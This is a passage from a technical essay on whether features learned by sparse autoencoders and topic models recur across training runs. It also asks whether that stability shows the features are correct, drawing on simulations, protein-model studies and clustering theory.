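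The comparison may also overstate the penalty's benefit because the ordinary SAEs were unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10 per cent of their features had a similar decoder direction in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues found that up to 64 per cent of features recurred between runs on the same language model. A weight penalty would probably help less if the SAE were already stable.

The surviving features seemed better for steering. A language-model judge detected the expected change in the generated text in 13.0 per cent of trials, compared with 6.3 per cent without the penalty. But the trials covered only features with a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference between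 that and 6.3 per cent. The penalty therefore helps someone who steers only with features that have descriptions, but it may not improve steering across the whole dictionary.

### Constraining the dictionary

Some SAE designs reduce the number of equivalent solutions that training can reach. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, build each decoder direction from examples in the training data instead of letting it point anywhere. Anchor words constrain topic models in a similar way, because the extreme profiles in the data determine the topics. Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with them on GPT-2, so their benefits for language models remain unproven.

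Ordered dictionaries rank the features and require the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then the first few dozen, and so on. Suppose the activations in the plane of the earlier example vary most toward the north-east. An SAE trained to reconstruct them with only one feature would learn the north-east direction, whatever its seed. Ordering therefore removes much of the freedom to rotate the axes. It does not help if the activations vary equally in every direction, because then no first axis is better than another.

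HierarchicalTopK applies a related idea by training one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. With 64 active features, 2.8 per cent of its features were unstable, compared with 9.8 per cent for TopK. Its explained variance was slightly lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892, but the gain in stability seems worth that loss for most purposes.

A different constraint changes which errors count. Ordinary training cares most about the directions in which activations vary most, so an SAE can be careless about the rest. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, the loss

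$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

gives more weight to the neglected directions as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, with a small constant $\lambda$ to keep the calculation stable. At $\alpha=0$ it is the usual squared error. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ could reduce instability but substantially lowered the explained variance. Some of that loss is built in, since explained variance measures exactly what the usual squared error rewards. A fairer test of the cost would also measure how well GPT-2 predicts text from the new reconstructions.

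## Whether agreement between runs shows that features are right

Pooling features, constraining the dictionary and choosing settings carefully can all make SAE runs agree more. The benefit depends on whether a feature that recurs across runs is more likely to be right, meaning that it matches a direction the network uses. Nobody knows those directions for a real network, so most of the direct evidence comes from simulations.

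Such tests have produced all four combinations of stable or unstable and right or wrong. The LDA example below comes from *Quantifying consistency and accuracy of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues, 2025), and the other three come from Song and colleagues. For the SAEs, recovery is the average cosine similarity between learned features and the true features they match best. Agreement is PW-MCC, the same kind of average calculated between the features of two runs.

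| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | TopK SAE with as many features as the data: recovery and agreement both about 0.97 | LDA on topics that share words: fits resemble one another more than the true topics |
| Unstable | TopK SAE with twice as many features as the data: recovery 0.95, agreement 0.77 | ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty: recovery 0.63, agreement similar |

### How two runs can agree and both be wrong

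Suppose a true feature has direction $f$, and two runs learn directions $a$ and $b$ for it, each with a cosine of $c$ to $f$. If all vectors have length one, each learned direction splits into a correct part and an error at right angles to it:

$$a=c\,f+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u,\qquad b=c\,f+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v .$$

The cosine between the two runs is then

$$\cos(a,b)=c^2+(1-c^2)\cos(u,v).$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\cos(u,v)$ is near zero and the agreement between runs is about $c^2$, so two runs with a recovery of 0.95 would have an agreement of about 0.90. But if both runs make the same error, they agree perfectly, however far they are from $f$. Two runs with a recovery of only 0.3 would also have an agreement of about 0.90 if their errors had a cosine of 0.89.

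Agreement is therefore good evidence of recovery only if the runs err independently. Song and colleagues call PW-MCC a "practical lower bound" on recovery, based on their simulations. Unrelated errors would keep agreement at or below recovery, because $c^2$ is never larger than $c$. Shared errors can push agreement above recovery, and then the bound fails.

Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem about when shared errors are impossible. It applies when every data vector combines at most $k$ directions and the data contain a rich enough set of combinations. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and rebuild the data perfectly with $k$ active features must then be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. If the true dictionary also meets these conditions, any run that meets them has found it.

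For a dictionary of $F$ features with $k$ active at a time, the theorem's set of combinations contains $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ vectors. Song and colleagues' test of an SAE of the right size used 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, so the formula gives 940,800. They generated only 50,000 vectors, and TopK still recovered the features almost perfectly, so a much smaller set can be enough. For 16,384 features with 20 active, the formula gives about $10^{133}$. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs on language models don't achieve. It helps explain why SAEs that agree across runs can also recover the true features, but it doesn't guarantee this for any real SAE.

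In the same test, the ReLU SAE's recovery of 0.63 was close to chance. With so few dimensions, the best one-to-one matching between two sets of 16 random directions has an average absolute cosine similarity of roughly 0.6.

### Repeated LDA fits that miss the true topics

Magsarjav and colleagues used LDA's own generative model to create artificial corpora, each with 1,000 documents, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10 true topics. (*Repeatability is not recovery*, mentioned earlier, is the revised version of their study.) They chose the topics' word probabilities in five ways, one of which gave each topic words that no other topic used. For each of the five, they generated 50 corpora and fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times, with a different seed each time.

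They then compared the fits with one another and with the true topics. For each corpus, they took the average similarity $\bar m$ and its variance $v$, and computed

$$\sqrt{(1-\bar m)^2+v^2}.$$

A score of 0 means perfect and constant similarity. With an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, the score is 0.1005, so in practice it is little more than one minus the average similarity. The results depended on the similarity measure and on whether the topics shared words:

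| Similarity measure | Topics with separate words | The other four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, all word probabilities | Fits much closer to one another than to the truth | Fits much closer to one another than to the truth |
| Jaccard, top ten words | Both nearly perfect, with the truth slightly closer | Fits closer to one another |
| Rank-biased overlap, top ten words in order | Truth closer | Fits closer to one another for three kinds, about equal for one |

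When topics had no words in common, LDA found the right top words but not the right probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This fits the theory of anchor words. When topics overlapped, repeated runs usually agreed on top words that were partly wrong.

Some of the shared error is harmless. All 50 fits of a corpus use the same text. If a word has a probability of 10 per cent in a topic but happens to make up 12 per cent of that topic's words in one corpus, every fit of that corpus will tend to estimate its probability at about 12 per cent. The fits then agree with one another more than with the truth, even though they have found the right topic. Comparing fits from different corpora would remove this kind of agreement.

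The simulation also made some true word lists almost impossible to recover. For one kind of topic, it drew word probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.0001. If that value applies to each of the 1,000 words, as is usual, an average topic has more than 90 per cent of its probability on a single word. The lower-ranked words in its true top ten would then hardly ever occur, so no method could put them in the right order.

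The first version of the study also found much smaller gaps in Jensen-Shannon similarity, and four of the five kinds of topic had very similar scores. So it is fairly safe to say that LDA fits can agree on something wrong, but these experiments don't establish how wrong they usually are.

SAEs can share errors for a different reason. The training loss can favour blending two concepts whatever the seed, as in the north-east example and in feature hedging. Training with more seeds would not necessarily expose such an error.

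### A shared random seed

Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial weights. This may have inflated the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2, since the Gemma Scope SAEs share one random seed. If two of these SAEs have the same shape, feature 500 in one layer and feature 500 in the next may have started in the same direction.

The formula for two runs also applies here, with the common starting direction in place of $f$. Suppose each feature ends training with a cosine of 0.84 to its start, and the two features' changes are otherwise unrelated to each other. The features then have a cosine of $0.84^2\approx0.71$, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, although their similarity comes entirely from the shared start.

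*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* followed a JumpReLU SAE, the design that Gemma Scope uses. After 10 per cent of training, most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Longer training may reduce this similarity further, so the size of the effect in Gemma Scope is uncertain.

Some of the matches between layers are probably genuine, because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. One way to estimate the seed's influence is to count the matched pairs that have the same number in both dictionaries. If the numbering were irrelevant, a one-to-one matching would contain about one such pair on average, whatever the dictionaries' width. Hundreds of such pairs would suggest that the seed influenced the matching.

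Runs with different seeds may still agree because they share the same training data, SAE design or language model. To attribute a feature to the language model, researchers must also change the data and the SAE design, and check that the feature doesn't appear in a randomised model.

### Features that several designs miss

Changing the SAE design doesn't remove every shared error. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs under favourable conditions, in a simulation with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, both matching the data. The true features ranged in frequency from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred.

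All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this simulation, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

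Unequal frequencies were not the only cause of poor recovery. When every true feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as recovery. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

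They also warn that this advantage may not carry over to language models, because partly frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on real activations. But that comparison is weak evidence about recovery, since it relies on the same scores they showed to be insensitive. TopK could still recover more true features on real activations without scoring higher.

The experiment measured recovery rather than agreement between runs, but it also shows a limit of every stability score. Matching compares only features that the runs have learned, so a rare feature that every run misses is never counted. A set of SAEs could agree perfectly on the common features, and we could not tell from the score whether they had missed others.

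### Right features that do not return

A dictionary can also score well on recovery and poorly on agreement. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 true features, 8 active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 160 features. Recovery was 0.95, but agreement was 0.77. They call the cause "selection ambiguity". With so much spare capacity, several learned features can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different sets.

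Part of the gap comes from how the two scores are calculated. Recovery is averaged over only the 80 learned features that best match the true ones, while agreement is averaged over all 160. If the 80 well-matched features agree at about 0.90 across runs, the other 80 must average about 0.64 for the overall average to be 0.77. The instability may therefore be mostly in features the data didn't need. In a real model, though, a researcher can't tell which features those are.

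SAEs on language models probably have fewer features than the model has concepts. When an SAE had 80 features and there were 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60. If the runs' errors were unrelated, agreement would be about $0.75^2\approx0.56$, so most of the errors may have been independent. The recovery score covers only the 80 best matches. The other 720 true features had no learned feature, so a recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that the SAE found three-quarters of the true features.

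Song and colleagues then divided the 800 features into ten groups of differing frequency, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features that matched a group grew roughly with its frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, about 38 of the SAE's 80 features match the most common group, and one or two match the rarest. The SAE also recovered the common groups better.

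In a larger simulation, agreement between runs also rose with frequency. So stability and correctness may go together partly because both depend on how often a feature fires. To find out whether stability helps predict correctness beyond what frequency already predicts, researchers have to compare features of similar frequency.

### Readable features found in only one run

Real SAEs contain many features that make sense but don't reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the features of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, then tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average detection score was 0.72.

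Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a sizeable share of those found in only one run also scored well. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Another feature responded to "the" and other common words in legal language such as disclaimers and licences, and scored 0.91. Its closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.27.

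Paulo and Belrose chose their examples because they scored high in one run and low in the other, so the examples show that such features exist, not that they are typical. Most poorly matched features had low or average scores. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, stable features also had better descriptions on average, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

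These unstable features are readable, but that doesn't make them right. The pattern is real in the text, since abbreviated country names occur in court citations, and the other run may have missed it or split it across several features. However, a high detection score can't establish that Pythia uses the pattern as a unit, because features of randomised language models can also score well.

### Whether stable topic models match human categories

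Researchers can compare a topic model's results with categories that people have assigned to the documents. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* for 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. They compared MALLET, a program that fits LDA by Gibbs sampling, with four neural topic models. They ran each model ten times for every combination of corpus, vocabulary size and number of topics, with different randomly chosen settings.

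They measured instability by matching topics between runs and averaging the rank-biased distance between their word lists. To measure the match with human categories, they assigned each document to its largest topic. Their purity score is high when the documents in a topic share one human label and the documents with one label share a topic. These are the results for 50 topics on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words and the most detailed human labels:

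| Model | Distance between runs (lower is more stable) | Match with human categories |
|---|---|---|
| MALLET | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| D-VAE | 0.63 | 0.48 |

MALLET did best on both stability and match with human categories, and it was the most consistent top performer across the whole study. But among the neural models, the most stable one tied for the worst match with human categories, while the least stable, D-VAE, matched them nearly as well as MALLET. A researcher who knew only which of two models was more stable could not have inferred which one matched human categories better.

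The runs differed in their settings as well as their random seeds, so the distances also reflect sensitivity to settings. With fixed settings, the neural models became more stable and matched human categories better, though MALLET still did better in most comparisons. The human labels are also only one reasonable way to divide the documents, so a topic model could find a real theme that spans several Wikipedia categories and score lower for it.

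Hoyle and colleagues also combined the ten runs of each model by grouping similar topics and averaging each group. The combined model matched human categories better than the median run in 97 per cent of the comparisons and was never worse than the worst run.

Averaging helps by cancelling errors that the runs don't share. For directions, the average of $N$ runs with recovery $c$ and unrelated errors has a recovery of

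$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/N}}.$$

Averaging ten runs that each have a recovery of 0.75 would raise recovery to about 0.96 if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 0.75 if all ten made the same error. The improvement in Hoyle and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least some errors differed between runs. It also gives researchers a practical reason to train more than once, even if they care only about the final model.

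### Stable features in a protein model

The best evidence on individual SAE features comes from a study of Boltz-1, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists have annotated what many positions in proteins do, so Jedryszek and Crook could compare features with those annotations. They defined a feature's stability as its average cosine similarity with its matches in two other runs.

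Jedryszek and Crook had a language model do intruder tests on 141 features that fired fairly rarely. Nine of the 17 features with a stability of at least 0.5 passed, compared with only eight of the other 124. Stability was clearly informative here, but they had chosen this frequency range after finding no difference in an earlier comparison of features that fired often.

A larger test without a language model also found that the effect depended on frequency. It scored 12,204 features from 21 layers on how well they matched any of 15 annotated properties of proteins. The last column below compares the share of stable features that matched a property with the share of all features in the same band:

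| How often the feature fires | Advantage of stable features |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.88 times |
| 20th to 60th percentile | 1.97 times |
| 60th to 80th percentile | 1.08 times |
| Top fifth | 1.03 times |

When Jedryszek and Crook calculated the percentiles separately for each layer, the advantage disappeared only in the most frequent fifth of features. Someone who tested only those features would therefore conclude that stability is unrelated to quality.

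Another weakness of the intruder test is that it seems to have favoured features that fire on one kind of amino acid, which also tend to reappear in other runs. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted for the judge was right in 36.3 per cent of trials, slightly more than the language model's 34.3 per cent. A measure of how consistently a feature fires on one amino acid, which needed no extra training runs, selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed. Jedryszek and Crook found this measure using the same 141 features, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

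Some of the most interesting features were unstable. Four of them fired on the amino acids histidine and cysteine at places where a protein binds zinc. The histidines and cysteines they fired on were known zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as histidines and cysteines in general. A fifth feature fired on the histidine in a three-amino-acid pattern found in many kinases, a family of enzymes. It detected nine of the 23 examples in the data. All five features had a stability between 0.21 and 0.41, so a filter at 0.5 would have removed them.

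These five features may not have reappeared because different runs use different axes in the same subspace. Jedryszek and Crook checked for this by comparing groups of features that fire together. The groups overlapped between runs by 0.13 for the five features and by 0.36 for ordinary amino-acid features, which gave no sign of a shared subspace. The check covered only five features and one way of forming the groups, so it doesn't rule out a shared subspace.

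Among the features that passed the intruder test, the descriptions of stable features were also no more accurate than those of unstable ones. Sixteen of these descriptions made a testable claim about context, such as zinc binding. The claim held for seven of the eight unstable features and four of the eight stable ones. These numbers are too small to show that unstable features have more accurate descriptions, especially as two of the stable failures rested on only a few firings. The annotations also can't show that Boltz-1 relies on the zinc features when it predicts a shape. Testing that would require changing the features and observing the effect on the prediction.

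### What stability and instability justify

The 141 Boltz-1 features give a rough idea of how much one stability result should change a researcher's mind. Stable features made up 9 of the 17 that passed the intruder test and 8 of the 124 that failed. Learning that a feature is stable therefore multiplies the odds that it would pass by

$$\frac{9/17}{8/124}\approx 8.2,$$

while learning that it is unstable multiplies them by

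$$\frac{8/17}{116/124}\approx 0.5.$$

In this sample, if a feature reappeared in another run, that was fairly strong evidence that it was readable, but if it didn't reappear, that was weak evidence that it was unreadable. The figures would differ for another model or frequency range, and they measure readability, not correctness.

A feature that returns under many seeds is not an accident of one random start, but it may still be an effect of the data, the SAE's loss or a shared limitation of the method. Features with similar directions can also have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass an output test, which compares the effects of removing each feature. On the vision model DINOv2, the share that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to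 layer 11, so similar directions were a better guide to similar effects in some layers than in others.

Instability shows that one run's dictionary is not an exact and complete list of the network's features, although it doesn't justify discarding any particular feature. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison of nine runs, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Those features may be real, which would mean that every run missed many real features, or false, which would mean that every run contains many false ones. The runs may also have used different axes for the same subspace, in which case no single set of axes is the correct one.

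### The case for still demanding stability

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of what the network uses. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful if it is stable. Their most convincing argument is that researchers put a lot of effort into describing features and tracing the circuits they form, and much of that work is lost if the features change whenever someone retrains the SAE. This argument holds even if the features don't correspond to anything real.

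They also argue that stability makes it easier to trust SAEs trained on private data, which outsiders can't examine. If a company reports that the same features appeared in all ten runs, outsiders can rule out a lucky seed, but the runs may all share a bias from the private data.

Some researchers object that demanding stability could discourage exploration or distract from the larger structures that features form. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but they want evidence of stability for stronger claims about causes or safety. They also point out that a circuit is hard to check if its parts change from run to run. Matching the evidence to the claim in this way seems sensible. An engineer who has tested that a feature steers a model as intended can keep using that SAE, whether or not the feature would appear in another run. But a researcher who claims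 to have found the units the network itself uses needs to show that the features recur across runs, and needs other evidence as well.

Song and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report agreement scores, ideally broken down by how often features fire. Their results and the Boltz-1 study both support the breakdown, since an overall average can hide rare features that hardly ever reappear in other runs. Using agreement to choose between SAEs is riskier. A researcher can raise the score by training a smaller dictionary that leaves out rare features, and can make it perfect by reusing the same seed, data and settings. As with NPMI, agreement may stop being a useful check once developers start optimising it.

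## Choosing how many topics or features to learn

Smaller models tend to give more similar results between runs, so a researcher can often get a stable result just by shrinking the model. Stability alone therefore can't justify a model's size. For a topic model, the size is the number of topics, $K$. For an SAE, researchers have to choose both the width and the L0. Topic-model researchers have proposed many rules for choosing $K$, and these can give different values for the same texts.

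### How the rules disagree on one small corpus

Most rules fit the model at several values of $K$ and keep the one with the best score. Four scores are common:

- *Held-out likelihood.* The best $K$ gives unseen documents the highest probability.
- *Coherence.* The best $K$ has the highest average coherence by a formula such as NPMI.
- *Least similarity.* Cao and colleagues (2009) choose the $K$ at which the topics have the lowest average cosine similarity to one another, since a model with too many topics tends to contain near-duplicates.
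- *Stability.* Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, choose the $K$ whose topics change least when they fit the model to different samples of the documents.

A different approach treats $K$ as unknown and infers it together with the topics.

The invented newspaper from earlier, with its equal numbers of British and American articles on politics and sport, shows how the four scores can conflict. The model again gives each article one topic, and 60 per cent of the words concern the subject. Now let each subject and each country have ten equally common words of its own. The best fits then score as follows:

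| Topics | Typical probability of an unseen word | Average similarity between topics | Groupings that tie for the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.40 | many |

Choosing the number of topics by likelihood gives four, because a fifth wouldn't improve the fit. Choosing the number with the least similar topics gives two, because the British and American politics topics share all their political words. Stability doesn't distinguish two from four, because in both cases one grouping fits better than any other and a perfect fitting procedure would find it every time. With three topics, runs would disagree, because splitting politics by country fits as well as splitting sport. Coherence is no help in choosing among these, because each subject's topics have the same top ten words whether $K$ is 2, 3 or 4.

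Two and four are both reasonable choices for the number of topics, because the newspaper has two subjects and four kinds of article. The scores reflect different parts of that structure.

### Testing the stability rule on labelled texts

Greene and colleagues tested their rule on eight collections of articles that people had already sorted into categories. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of LDA. NMF approximates the table of word weights in each document as the product of two smaller tables, one of topics and one of topic amounts, with no negative numbers. The procedure has five steps:

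1. Draw 100 random samples, each with 80 per cent of the documents.
2. For each $K$ from 2 to 12, fit NMF to the whole collection from a fixed starting point. This gives a reference set of topics.
3. Fit NMF to each sample with the same $K$ and a random start.
4. Match each sample's topics one-to-one with the reference topics, and average the similarity of the pairs.
5. Average over the 100 samples, plot the result against $K$, and look for peaks.

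For two topics, they compare the top $t$ words by average Jaccard similarity,

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{d=1}^{t}\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{|A_d\cup B_d|},$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of each topic. The lists "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award" share three of seven different words, a plain Jaccard overlap of 0.43. Their average Jaccard similarity is only 0.15, because the shared words come late in the lists. Greene and colleagues used the top 20 words for the main results, although lists of 10 to 100 words gave nearly the same curves.

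| Collection | Human categories | Where stability was high |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5 | 5 |
| BBC sport | 5 | 4, with a lower peak at 5 |
| *Guardian*, 2013 | 6 | 3 and 6 |
| *Irish Times*, 2013 | 7 | 2 and 7 |
| *New York Times*, 1999 | 4 | a trough at 4 |
| *New York Times*, 2003 | 7 | 2, 4 and 7 |
| Wikipedia, broad labels | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Wikipedia, fine labels | 10 | 5 and 10 |

The number of topics in the human labels is among the peaks for six of the eight collections, but an analyst without the labels would usually see several peaks and could not tell which one matched them. On the *Guardian* articles, an older stability method based on which documents are grouped together found only the peak at 3. At that number, one topic combined books, fashion and music, another combined politics and business, and the third covered football.

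The trough for the *New York Times* in 1999 arose because NMF often split sport, a single category in the labels, into basketball and baseball, but not in every sample. Greene and colleagues suggest that the labels don't describe these articles well, which seems fair, so a mismatch with the labels doesn't always count against the rule.

The peaks at 2 are more worrying because they generally came from one small, distinctive topic and one large topic that contained everything else. A leftover topic like this can reappear as reliably as a good one. On Wikipedia with fine labels, the five-topic model scored a high 0.87 even though one of its topics mixed opera, horse racing and car engines.

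In practice, the stability curve may have no useful peak. Patel, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, applied the method to 261,342 papers, and stability stayed high even beyond 25 topics. They chose 20 topics after reading them.

### Stable results with the wrong number of clusters

The leftover topics reflect a more general limit on using stability to choose $K$. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that, with enough data, stability depends on whether the best solution is unique. If a single clustering has the lowest error and the algorithm finds it, large samples lead to nearly the same clustering, whether or not $K$ is right. Samples lead to different clusterings if the data have a symmetry that turns one best clustering into another.

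Their examples use K-means, which places $K$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are no clusters, but the best solution for any $K$ is to cut the line into $K$ equal pieces, so K-means is stable for every $K$.

Now suppose half the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. There are two clear clusters, and $K=3$ is unstable because splitting the left cluster works exactly as well as splitting the right one. But if the right cluster has slightly more points, splitting it becomes the single best solution, and $K=3$ is stable too. The same would happen to the invented newspaper if it printed slightly more politics than sport. In both examples, the wrong number is unstable only when the two halves are perfectly balanced, which is rare in real data.

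Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later showed that a clustering is stable if few data points lie near the boundaries between clusters. They also found counterexamples to the reverse, so stability doesn't guarantee that few points lie near the boundaries.

Choosing the $K$ with the lowest raw instability also favours small values, because instability rises with $K$ even for data without clusters (*Clustering Stability*, von Luxburg, 2010). One correction divides the instability by its value on data without clusters, though von Luxburg says that in her experience this often changes nothing. Greene and colleagues used uncorrected scores, which may have contributed to their scores peaking at $K = 2$.

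The 2006 theorem assumes independent samples, plenty of data and an algorithm that finds the best possible solution. SAEs have plenty of data for common features, but their training clearly doesn't meet the last condition, since different starting weights lead to different local solutions. Ben-David and colleagues expected instability from imperfect optimisation to fade as the sample grows, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs the instability levelled off.

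We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how stable an SAE of a given width should be. Its warning still applies, because the solution with the uniquely lowest training loss can be wrong for an SAE too. The width with the highest agreement between seeds may just be one where a single solution has clearly lower loss than the others.

### Models that infer the number

A Dirichlet process mixture seems to avoid choosing $K$. It allows infinitely many components, and the data determine how many are in use. In the model's prior, each new data point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. Researchers have used the inferred number of clusters to count antelope populations and group genes.

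*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that a Dirichlet process mixture can get the number of clusters wrong even when all the data come from one normal distribution. The mixture's components were normal distributions with the correct variance. As the amount of data grew, the probability that the model gave to there being only one cluster went to 0.

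The reason is that the prior makes tiny extra clusters cheap. With $\alpha=1$, the prior probability that all $n$ points form one cluster is $1/n$. The probability of one particular point sitting alone, with the rest together, is only $1/(n(n-1))$, but there are $n$ points to choose from. The total is

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n(n-1)}=\frac{1}{n-1},$$

which is slightly more than $1/n$. Putting one point in its own cluster costs little in fit, so the data can't rule it out. Splits of two, three or more points add further alternatives, with contributions roughly proportional to $1/2$, $1/3$ and so on. This sum has no upper limit, and it eventually overwhelms the single cluster.

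In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extended the weaker result, that the model never settles on the true number, to many other distributions, including the multinomial, which describes word counts. On simulated data from four components, the fitted model typically had four large clusters and a few tiny ones. Miller and Harrison stress that the model is still excellent for estimating the overall distribution, but that it is a mistake to treat its cluster count as a finding.

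The result holds even if the data don't come exactly from a finite mixture, but it assumes a fixed $\alpha$ and applies in the limit of infinite data. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that nobody knows how quickly the problem sets in, so on a modest dataset the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more. The theorem covers models that assign each document to one cluster, so it doesn't directly cover topic models in which a document mixes several topics.

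Miller and Harrison's remedy is to put a prior on the number of components, which leads to the true number if the components have exactly the assumed shape. But *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that under even slight misspecification, the probability of any particular finite number goes to 0. If a cluster is not quite Gaussian, the model keeps adding Gaussians to fit its shape more closely. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the same warning. Another remedy is to merge similar clusters and remove tiny ones after fitting, which *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) treats as a possible way to recover the right number.

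Misspecification is the more serious problem for texts. The vocabulary of Mimno and Blei's naval topic changed when ironclads replaced wooden ships, so no single word distribution fits it. A model that infers $K$ would probably split it into several topics if given enough speeches.

An ordinary SAE has a fixed width and no probability distribution over the number of features, so neither theorem applies to it directly. But SAEs can have a closely related misspecification problem. If a concept lies along a curve, as Bhalla and colleagues found for ages and days of the week, an SAE can always approximate it better with more straight directions. The number of features it learns for that concept then depends on the width and the training loss, and the concept has no true number of features.

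### Splitting and absorption

Widening an SAE can change the features that a smaller one learned, as well as add new ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives an example in which a model represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog", with all three directions perpendicular and equally strong.

With one feature, an SAE does best by learning a direction that is mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in, and this feature fires on every pet. With two features, it can learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" and rebuild both animals perfectly with one active feature each, but then no feature fires on every pet. This is *feature splitting*, in which a general feature breaks up into more specific ones. With three features, the SAE could learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but would then need two active features per animal. The L1 penalty for each animal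 would be 2, compared with 1.41 for the combined direction, so the training loss is still lower for the split version. Whether extra width restores the general feature depends on how strongly training limits feature activity.

A general feature can also survive but develop gaps. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, calls this *feature absorption*. The prefix experiments in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* contain a good example. The table shows how often the best feature for "begins with the letter a" fired on four groups of words:

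| Width | Active features | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the "a" feature on most words starting with those letters, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. Someone who read only the "a" feature's activating examples would see a clean pattern and miss the exceptions, and an intrusion test would miss them too.

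The arithmetic behind absorption is simple. If the general feature has strength $p$ and direction $a$, and the specific one has strength $c$ and direction $b$, then

$$p\,a+c\,b=(p-c)\,a+c\,(a+b).$$

When $p=c$, the general feature switches off and the SAE uses one fewer active feature without losing any accuracy. If the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, $p-c$ is negative in those cases, so an SAE with only positive activations can't use this version. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* relies on such cases to guarantee that large SAEs recover both general and specific features. Nobody has established how often they occur in real models.

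### The case against a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no width gives a complete list of basic features. They tested this in two ways.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested for completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the added features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing something. Others could replace features it already had. The paper also tested whether features are basic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many directions broke down into interpretable parts. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

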